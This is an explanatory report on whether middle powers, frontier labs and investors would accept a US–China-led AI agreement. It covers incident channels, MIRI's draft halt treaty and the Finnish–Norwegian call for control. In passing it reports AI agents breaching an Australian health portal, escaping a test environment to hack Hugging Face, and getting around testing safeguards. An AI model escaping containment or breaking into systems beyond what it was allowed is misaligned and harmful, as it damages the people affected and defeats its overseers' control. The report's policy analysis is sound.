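# Political viability of a global AI treaty: what would lead middle powers, AI labs and investors to accept a US–China-led agreement

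## What a US–China-led AI agreement would be and whose acceptance it needs

In a US–China-led agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the US and Chinese governments would settle the main terms between themselves, then ask other states to join. No such agreement exists. During 2026 the two governments worked on something much smaller, a dialogue about AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, while their leaders spoke of going further. Nearly all the companies that develop the most capable models are American or Chinese, so a deal between the two governments could in principle cover most of the activity that people worry about. But the chips, data centres and money behind those models come from many countries and largely from private sources, and their owners have made no commitments. How much their acceptance matters depends on how strong the agreement is.

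### From an incident channel to a halt

The lightest version of an agreement is an incident channel, in which each government undertakes to warn the other when an AI system causes, or threatens to cause, serious harm across the border. Even this would require AI companies to cooperate. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to oblige its own major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Other states would have almost no role, even when they are harmed. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal this year, for example, but Australia would not be part of a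 US–China channel.

Shared safety standards would go further. The two governments would agree on how developers must test a model before release, which dangerous abilities to look for and what safeguards to have. Labs design many of these tests and hold the models, so officials could hardly write the standards without them. Other governments' acceptance would matter too, because some have their own rules. The European Union's AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU market, wherever they built them. If the EU kept a different standard from the US and China, developers would have to meet both or choose between markets.

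Verified limits on training come next. Verification means checking that the other parties keep the agreement. The limit would probably be a compute threshold, a cap on the total number of computing operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that practical rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach an illustrative cap of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would reach it in about 290. A cluster in any country could reach the cap, so inspectors would need to know about every large cluster in the world.

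On 16 November, Washington announced rules to close a gap in its export controls that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A training limit that covered only the United States and China would have the same gap, because companies could train their models elsewhere.

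The most demanding version would be a halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, which makes some official statements sound more dramatic than they are. Neither government has proposed a halt, though it has advocates in American politics. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. A single state outside the agreement could defeat a halt if it had enough chips and skilled people, and more states would likely reach that point as training methods became more efficient. A halt would therefore need close to universal cooperation for years.

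### The outsiders and what they can withhold

A middle power is a state that does not lead in frontier AI but has enough wealth, technology, market size or diplomatic weight to help or hinder an agreement. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain, France, India, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies are examples, though they have little else in common. Their refusal to sign would take away some of the agreement's standing, but their refusal to enforce it would do more damage, because a limit on training is worth little if the government that hosts a data centre will not let anyone inspect it. A few of these states are also home to suppliers that the AI industry cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips.

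Middle powers' leverage can change. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Those governments therefore have an alternative when Washington makes them an offer, but they would have much less of one if Washington and Beijing made the offer together. Hosting data centres is another source of leverage. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build them abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. If he carries that out, middle powers will have fewer data centres to inspect and less to lose.

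A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. US examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Governments can regulate labs, but labs know things that governments do not, such as what a model did during a failed test, how large a training run was, and which safety evaluations are easy to game. Labs can withhold this information and their technical cooperation without breaking the law.

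Washington currently relies on goodwill for much of this. At the end of September, leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump, which he called morally binding. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies have since promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The commitments it lists do not include a duty to tell the government about incidents, which Triolo thinks is the first thing an incident channel requires.

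Investors are the people and institutions whose capital pays for labs, chips and data centres. They include shareholders in listed technology companies, venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and lenders. They can withhold capital and political backing, and politicians notice both. According to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), Trump told a Fox News correspondent after the November summit that he was open to reasonable AI rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors will not sign an international agreement, but this remark suggests they already have some influence over how far the American side would go.

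(The groups overlap. Gulf sovereign funds own stakes in several American labs, for example, so a Gulf government might weigh a treaty partly as a shareholder.)

### Three meanings of acceptance

Saying that these groups must "accept" an agreement hides a good deal, since acceptance can mean open support, compliance or merely not obstructing.

A government or company that gives open support argues for the agreement in public and puts money or expertise into making it work. Compliance means doing what the rules require, even if reluctantly or without having signed anything. For example, the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China for years without any treaty on AI. Not obstructing requires even less. It means that a lab does not fund a campaign against ratification, a state does not offer itself as a haven for banned training runs, and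 investors do not punish every company that complies.

These can come apart in practice. A state may sign with a flourish and never inspect anything. A lab may obey a law that it lobbied against. As a rough judgement, the least that would be enough from each group looks like this:

| Agreement | Middle powers | Frontier labs | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Not obstructing | Compliance with reporting duties | Not obstructing |
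| Shared safety standards | Compliance, at least in the large markets | Open support from some labs, to design and run the tests | Not obstructing |
| Verified limits on training | Compliance by states that supply key chip technology or host large data centres | Compliance, including with inspections | Not obstructing, despite lower expected returns |
| Halt to work on superintelligence | Compliance by nearly every state with enough chips, for as long as the halt lasts | Compliance, against current business plans | Not obstructing, after what could be very large losses |

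Open support is rarely essential on this account. But a government is unlikely to inspect its own industry for a decade for the sake of a treaty it dislikes, so compliance with the more demanding obligations probably depends on some support.

### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by early December 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. After the May meeting, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

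The September summit gave the dialogue a specific project, an AI incident alert system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After the summit, both governments announced that they would set up the alert channel and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

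This is the best-documented part of the record, because each side put it in writing. A White House fact sheet published late on 25 September provides for a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a bilateral channel for SI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry's wording, which appears in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, is close in substance. It says the leaders agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's text kept using "AI".

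Neither text settles what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the hotline. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. This distinction matters for a hotline because a government has reason to report an accident quickly, so that the other side does not mistake it for an attack, but no reason to report an attack of its own.

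Two months later, the channel was still only planned. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent spoke of establishing it in a speech in New York on 10 November and said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. Separately that month, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for such testing. That would be a first step towards shared safety standards, but the two sides would still be far from agreeing on which tests a model must pass.

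The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting is harder to establish. In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the state news agency Xinhua. Both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

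Bessent is the only source for the most specific result. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* carry the Reuters and Bloomberg reports, but both rely on that interview. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting contains the general line about human control but names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

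Beijing's wording is compatible with Bessent's, so he may well have reported the conversation accurately, but his version leaves the scope open. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of every target, while "major military actions" might cover only the launch of a campaign. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would count as human involvement, or whether the commander must confirm each strike. Xi and Joe Biden set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

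Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still. At the White House on 20 November, he said that he and Xi would make them, "the two of us", but gave no details of their content or timing. A day earlier, at the summit in Shenzhen, he had rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two statements can be reconciled, because Trump objects to what he calls globalist regulation but seems willing to consider moderate rules that he negotiates with Xi personally. He also described the two countries as the only serious players, and Bessent insisted in the same week that America must stay ahead. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), that Washington appears to want the two countries to manage risks jointly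 while it keeps its technological advantage. If he is right, other governments would probably be invited to join late, if at all.

The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (aif.ru, 2026, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*). Reuters expected tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, to be the main unfinished business there. Most of the larger middle powers belong to the G20, so the summit would be a natural place to bring them into a discussion of AI, but that looks unlikely. In July, sources described an American plan to host the summit with a much-reduced agenda, as a backdrop for Trump and Xi (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

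By early December the United States and China had an incident channel on paper, a dialogue and an unwritten understanding about weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results may already be close to the most their current relationship allows.

### Treaty, executive agreement, political declaration

None of this is a treaty, which in international law is a written agreement between states that they intend to be legally binding, whatever they call it. In US constitutional law, the term covers only agreements that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present have consented. An executive agreement binds the United States internationally in the same way, but the president concludes it without that vote, either on his own constitutional authority or with authority from Congress. A political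 declaration creates no legal obligation, though a state that breaks one damages its reputation.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued what looks like a political declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The AI results are looser. In September each government published its own account, in its own vocabulary, of what it had agreed, and the military understanding has no published text.

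The form of an agreement affects whether other states can join it. They can accede to a treaty that is open to them or endorse a declaration, but a remark in a television interview gives them nothing to join. None of these forms would normally bind a company directly. Labs would have to comply only once governments had turned the commitments into domestic law, so they would have another chance to resist even after a treaty was agreed.

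### Four views and the questions that divide them

There are roughly four views on what should come next. One is that the United States and China should agree first, because they have the models, and bring in other states afterwards. Another is that other states must help write the rules if they are expected to enforce them. A third is that middle powers should stop waiting for an invitation and either bargain as a bloc or choose a side. The fourth is that no binding treaty is attainable or desirable now. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", while Trump objects to globalist regulation itself.

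People who hold these views mostly disagree about five things:

1. What would middle powers gain and lose by joining? If the two powers can win them over with benefit sharing (access to models, computing power, expertise or money in return for accepting limits), then settling the terms first costs little. If what they want is a say, it may cost a lot.

2. Would other states regard a two-power treaty as legitimate? Legitimacy is the belief among those whom a rule governs that its makers had the right to make it. It can rest on a fair procedure or on good results, and a US–China deal would start with only the second.

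3. Could the parties trust one another to comply? Each might be willing to hold back if it were sure that the other would too, which is known as an assurance problem. The fear is breakout, an attempt to gain a decisive lead by breaking or leaving the agreement before others can respond.

4. What would lead frontier labs to support a treaty? A lab that expects its rivals to face the same limits may welcome them. A lab that expects rivals to cheat, or that thinks it is about to win, has much less reason to.

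5. How much would investors bear? An incident channel costs them next to nothing, whereas a halt would remove some of the future profits that they have already paid for.

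## The view that the United States and China should agree first

Since most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, supporters of a two-power start argue that restraint in France or India achieves little while these two race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, but if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are loose, but they explain why supporters want the two countries to agree first. A deal would give them some time to bring in other states before anyone else reached the frontier.

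Two governments can also settle terms more easily than 190. Eoin McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, points out that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970, about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. Governments are unlikely to have that long to agree on AI. But bilateral talks can also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years, on and off, negotiating the START arms reduction treaty of 1991. American and Chinese officials first met for a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, six months after their governments had recognised the need for one. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

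A treaty between two states may be quicker to agree but less durable, because it can end as soon as either loses interest. The NPT has survived and now has 191 parties, whereas the United States left one of its main nuclear treaties with Russia in 2019 and Russia suspended its part in another in 2023. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a related trade-off for a different proposal, a joint project to build human-level AI. It argues that a project led by a smaller group would be more feasible than a UN-led one, but less legitimate.

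### The MIRI draft

Scher and his co-authors belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. Their draft agreement, from November 2025, is probably the most detailed plan for a US–China-led halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and his co-authors argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement, so governments could accept it without being quite as pessimistic as MIRI.

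Article I commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence, so the ban also covers activities that "materially advance" towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for this ability directly, so the draft sets limits on computing power and treats any unauthorised training above them as an attempt to build superintelligence.

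| Total training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only techniques on an official list and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

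These limits are low. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed, would reach the 10^24 ceiling in about seven hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Companies could keep running those models but could not train successors with as much computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because better algorithms will get more capability out of the same computation by the time any agreement takes effect. They call their numbers best guesses. As a precedent for a limit below existing levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required its parties to scrap warships they already had.

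To make the ceiling enforceable, each party would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international staff. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, in some cases remotely. On the authors' fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so they think smaller clusters can safely stay outside the system. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council that runs the agreement could cap total production.

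Limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP now would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggests that for developers catching up with existing models, the yearly fall might be as high as 60-fold. The same hundredfold drop would then take under 14 months.

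The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. No party could fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited research, but research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. The restrictions on chip research could be especially costly for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose leading companies depend on improving their chips, memory or chipmaking machines with each generation.

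An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern all this. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspicious sites and appoint the head of the technical body. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The proposal keeps the membership small partly for speed, since a body with few members can revise the rules quickly when the technology changes.

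### What other states would owe, get and risk

The limits on training would apply equally to all members, but the founders would have far more control over them. A Brazilian university planning a mid-sized training run would need approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, while other members would have no comparable right. Those members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore their recommendations, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed. A member that disliked a new rule could leave, but would first have to give up its large clusters.

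The draft leaves council membership to negotiation, with the expectation that states with great power or particular leverage over AI development may get seats. According to the draft, the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other economically and militarily strong countries will join the agreement only if it serves their interests. But changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which needs consensus on the council, so both Washington and Beijing would have to approve each new member. Each new member would then hold a veto, which gives existing members a reason to keep the number down. The council may also invite selected states to its discussions without giving them a vote.

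In return, members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, and would owe nothing towards the regular budget, which the council members would fund. But the council would have to agree to every transfer of chip-making equipment, to guard against a state joining, building up a chip industry and then withdrawing.

In a companion post about states outside the agreement, MIRI suggests more generous terms, including access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses and technical help for lower-income countries, with richer members sharing the costs. None of the draft's fifteen articles requires any of this, so a middle power would mostly get permission to keep using the kind of AI it already has.

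Under the proposal, a state that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members would also need authorisation to sell it any other chip made at 28 nanometres or finer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. It could still rent AI chips in member states through the cloud, under monitoring, though members could end this too. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, so it would accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

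Article XII goes much further. As a last resort, it lets a member state respond with cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. Sanctions and diplomacy should normally come first, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Unauthorised training above the ceiling counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so on a literal reading a member could attack a non-signatory for training a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3. The requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate might protect such a country, but the council would review the action only afterwards.

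### An alliance against a common threat

Few governments would accept such terms for an ordinary arms control treaty. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta suspended their feud to fight Persia. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union within hours of the German invasion. China's Nationalists and Communists paused a civil war to resist Japan. These rivals still distrusted each other, but they cooperated because each feared a third party more. The post argues that Washington and Beijing would do the same if they saw superintelligence as a threat on the scale of Nazi Germany.

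The more familiar comparison is with nuclear non-proliferation, and the draft borrows many of its tools, including export controls and inspections. But MIRI thinks the comparison is misleading overall. Non-proliferation keeps a dangerous technology from spreading to more states and to terrorists while its existing owners keep theirs, whereas the draft would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating the technology at all. Non-proliferation also tends to preserve the status quo, while an alliance can dissolve once it reaches its goal. The halt is meant to last until researchers have learned to build superintelligence safely and governments have prepared for its effects.

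The post also leaves less room for deterrence than the draft does. In the scenario the post presents as plausible, either Washington or Beijing is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other is unsure enough to hesitate, while some companies and states still want to build it. Deterrence would fail against people who expect unlimited wealth and power, so the coalition would have to make it physically impossible for them to build superintelligence. The draft spells out the use of force on the grounds that a clear threat deters better and that written conditions may help prevent abuse.

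MIRI concedes that critics could call the threat unclear, not really external, or impossible to defeat. The second objection seems the most serious for middle powers. Poland and Norway joined the Allies against a country that had invaded them. But the companies closest to superintelligence are mostly American and Chinese, so a middle power would be joining an alliance led by the two states where most of the danger originates. Wartime alliances also tend to be brief (the Holy League against the Ottomans lasted from 1571 to 1573, according to the post), while this one might have to last for decades without a visible enemy.

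### A treaty that waits for danger

In a 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, AI safety advocates made a lighter proposal. They urged Trump and Xi to sign a conditional treaty whose limits would apply only if and when models came too close to posing a global threat, such as humans losing control of them. A global network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would judge whether a model was safe. China would have to join the network. Governments would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate.

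The article claims that a conditional treaty has two advantages. Neither government wants to regulate first and risk falling behind, and the treaty would bind both at once. It would also impose little burden if the danger turns out to be decades away, which matters because nobody knows when it will arrive. For the same reason, middle powers would probably find the treaty easier to accept. Several of them, including Britain and Japan, have their own safety institutes and so would take part in judging models, whereas under MIRI's draft they would mostly receive the results.

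But the article gives no thresholds and does not explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement. This would matter most when a country's company was about to pull ahead, because that country would have a strong reason to dispute the finding. Scher and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the warning might come only after the dangerous model existed. Governments would then have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires much more intrusive monitoring, and chips would have spread to more places by then. A conditional treaty is easier to sign because it assumes that the warning will come in time, but how likely that is depends mostly on how gradually AI improves.

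### Would other states follow?

The newspaper article asserts in one sentence, without argument, that the rest of the world will follow once China and the United States lead. MIRI's argument relies on chip supply, market access, security and outright pressure, which would not all produce the same kind of acceptance. A government consents if it would choose the agreement without being threatened, and merely complies if it gives in because refusing would harm it too much.

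Control over chips is the strongest part of the argument. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors. The lithography machines come from the Dutch firm ASML, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate memory supply. A country cut off from this chain would struggle to rebuild it, and its existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. It would probably comply, but it would also have a strong reason to develop its own chips, as China has done under American export controls.

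But much of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States and China. The two could use chips to discipline Brazil or Saudi Arabia only after Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands had agreed to help, and they would need something other than chips to secure that help. MIRI partly recognises this difficulty, since it names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the United States and China.

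Trade could supply some of the missing leverage. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, and MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. Governments would find a joint threat of this kind hard to resist, because they could not escape pressure from one power by turning to the other. They would comply, probably with some resentment. Offering shared use of computing clusters could win real consent from a country with few chips of its own. That offer would appeal less to Japan and France, which can buy their own chips.

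Security is a more likely reason for richer states to consent. Scher and colleagues list it as a benefit of joining but say little about what it would consist of, and their draft agreement contains no mutual defence clause. The draft does offer some assurance that nobody, including the United States and China, will build superintelligence, which no middle power could secure on its own. This appeals only to governments that already fear superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect others to sign once they understand the risks better, so the argument also depends on persuasion. A US–China halt would help persuade them, since neither country would give up so much over a danger it thought imaginary. But a suspicious government might instead conclude that the two leaders were halting development while they were ahead.

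North Korea and Iran are awkward examples of pressure, though MIRI offers them as good examples of how the world deals with states that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea got its bomb despite crippling sanctions, a failure acknowledged in the draft's commentary. Sabotage and air strikes damaged Iran's nuclear programme but did not secure its consent or willing compliance. Using such methods against a large democracy would also do far more damage to the countries applying them. AI may also be harder to contain than nuclear weapons because, as McNamara notes, others can copy many AI technologies fairly easily once someone has paid for the original innovation.

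Smaller states also have reason to hold back because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies. It costs most at the beginning, when few members share the work and there are many outsiders to watch. MIRI wants the founders to bear these early costs so that others can join cheaply later, which is sensible but also gives those states a reason to wait.

The best historical evidence for the claim is probably the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee that negotiated it, and nearly every other state eventually joined. However, that committee had eighteen members, and the nuclear powers promised eventual disarmament in return for other states not acquiring nuclear weapons. The case suggests that states will follow two leaders who bargain with them, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept a text the leaders have already finished. MIRI's argument makes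 compliance plausible for most states without an important role in the chip industry, but it is much weaker for the few whose help would make chip controls work.

### The missing political will

All this assumes that Washington and Beijing want a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in the conference version, published in July, that the political will did not yet exist. The mood has shifted somewhat since. By early December 2026, MIRI was pointing to calls from AI company chiefs and over a thousand employees for a possible industry slowdown, and declaring that the global conversation on AI had begun. This is still far from agreement on a ban on training models the size of DeepSeek-V3.

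MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects encouraging statements by Chinese leaders. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against reckless competition between countries. The October edition adds Xi's call at the 2026 World AI Forum for constant work to prevent loss of control. But Ding wanted all countries to discuss the rules under the United Nations, and Xi asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework". If they meant it, Beijing might be uncomfortable with a council made up of only the United States and China.

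The US and Chinese governments may have priorities other than an AI agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders' most immediate concern was using AI innovation to drive economic growth, and that hawkish attitudes in both countries hindered cooperation. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, wrote in 2026 that reciprocal restrictions could undermine the renewed dialogue, and that the Chinese government had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks.

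The draft responds with a staged path, presented as hypothetical rather than recommended. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second stage would add secure channels between officials, annual confidential disclosures about each side's most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of very large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles a small part of this stage. The two countries would negotiate training limits only in the third stage. Interested governments could join preliminary talks from the start, and in the second stage they could begin to disclose their own data centres and large models, using reporting formats that the United States and China had already worked out.

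## The view that other states must help write the rules

Supporters of a multilateral agreement want other governments to help design the reporting formats, limits and tests, rather than receive them from the United States and China.

Supporters of this view argue that AI can cause harm across borders, so the people who may suffer it should have a say in the rules. Australian officials had no control over the tests or safeguards behind the OpenAI agent that breached their health data portal. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for a global treaty, says that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe without cooperating. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, call for a more inclusive global dialogue and reject the idea of AI as "a race between a handful of countries or companies".

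There is also a practical argument. The two powers would need other states' help to control chips and inspect data centres, and officials who helped negotiate a limit are more likely to understand it and defend it at home. The argument is plausible, but nobody can test it yet, because no government has had to enforce an international limit on AI training.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

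The most prominent statement of this view is an appeal that Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026, days before Xi's visit to Washington. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is under 250 words long and closer to a petition than a draft treaty. The signatories cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. They want AI to stay under human control, and they want stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

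| Addressed to | What the signatories ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks | Who would make the tests mandatory, who counts as a qualified evaluator, what happens when a model fails |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region | What counts as a serious incident, who pays for the expertise |
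| UN member states | To "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | The thresholds, the institution's powers, its budget |

Some gaps in the joint statement make it hard to tell what the leaders are proposing. Leaders can hardly negotiate numbers in such a statement, and governments would have to settle those details later, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. But the signatories also ask companies to make tests mandatory, which only a government can do, and no signatory promises to pass a law. "Enable verification" could describe an agency with its own inspectors or an office that recommends methods. An institution that convenes states after a model has crossed a threshold also cannot stop anyone from building that model. Scher and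 colleagues see much the same problem in waiting for a warning.

Testing before release would not have prevented the best-known recent incident either, because the damage happened during a test. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Rules on how securely developers must run their tests would have helped more, though "safety protocols", read broadly, could include them.

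The signatories mostly describe shared safety standards, with verification as something to explore. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that they do not ask outright for a slowdown. Their position falls far short of the halt MIRI proposes.

### Who signed and why

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Eleven of the countries are European. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No leader from the United States, China, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea or Latin America signed at the launch. France is not on the Finnish presidency's list either, although its president, Emmanuel Macron, organised a similar appeal in November.

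Some signatories have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the Emirates have been building very large data centres, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. But Taiwan and South Korea, the other key chip suppliers, are not signatories, and no signatory promises to use its leverage.

Støre's main reason was fear of losing control. Five days before the launch, he argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. At the launch he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets humans stay in control. Stubb said people could respond to AI by competing, cooperating or withdrawing, and that cooperation was the right choice, according to the President of the Republic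 of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

Neither country relies on cooperation through the UN alone. In March, Norwegian and Canadian ministers discussed reducing their dependence on foreign technology and agreed to explore joint work on frontier models, according to the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026). Canada and Finland later issued the *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026).

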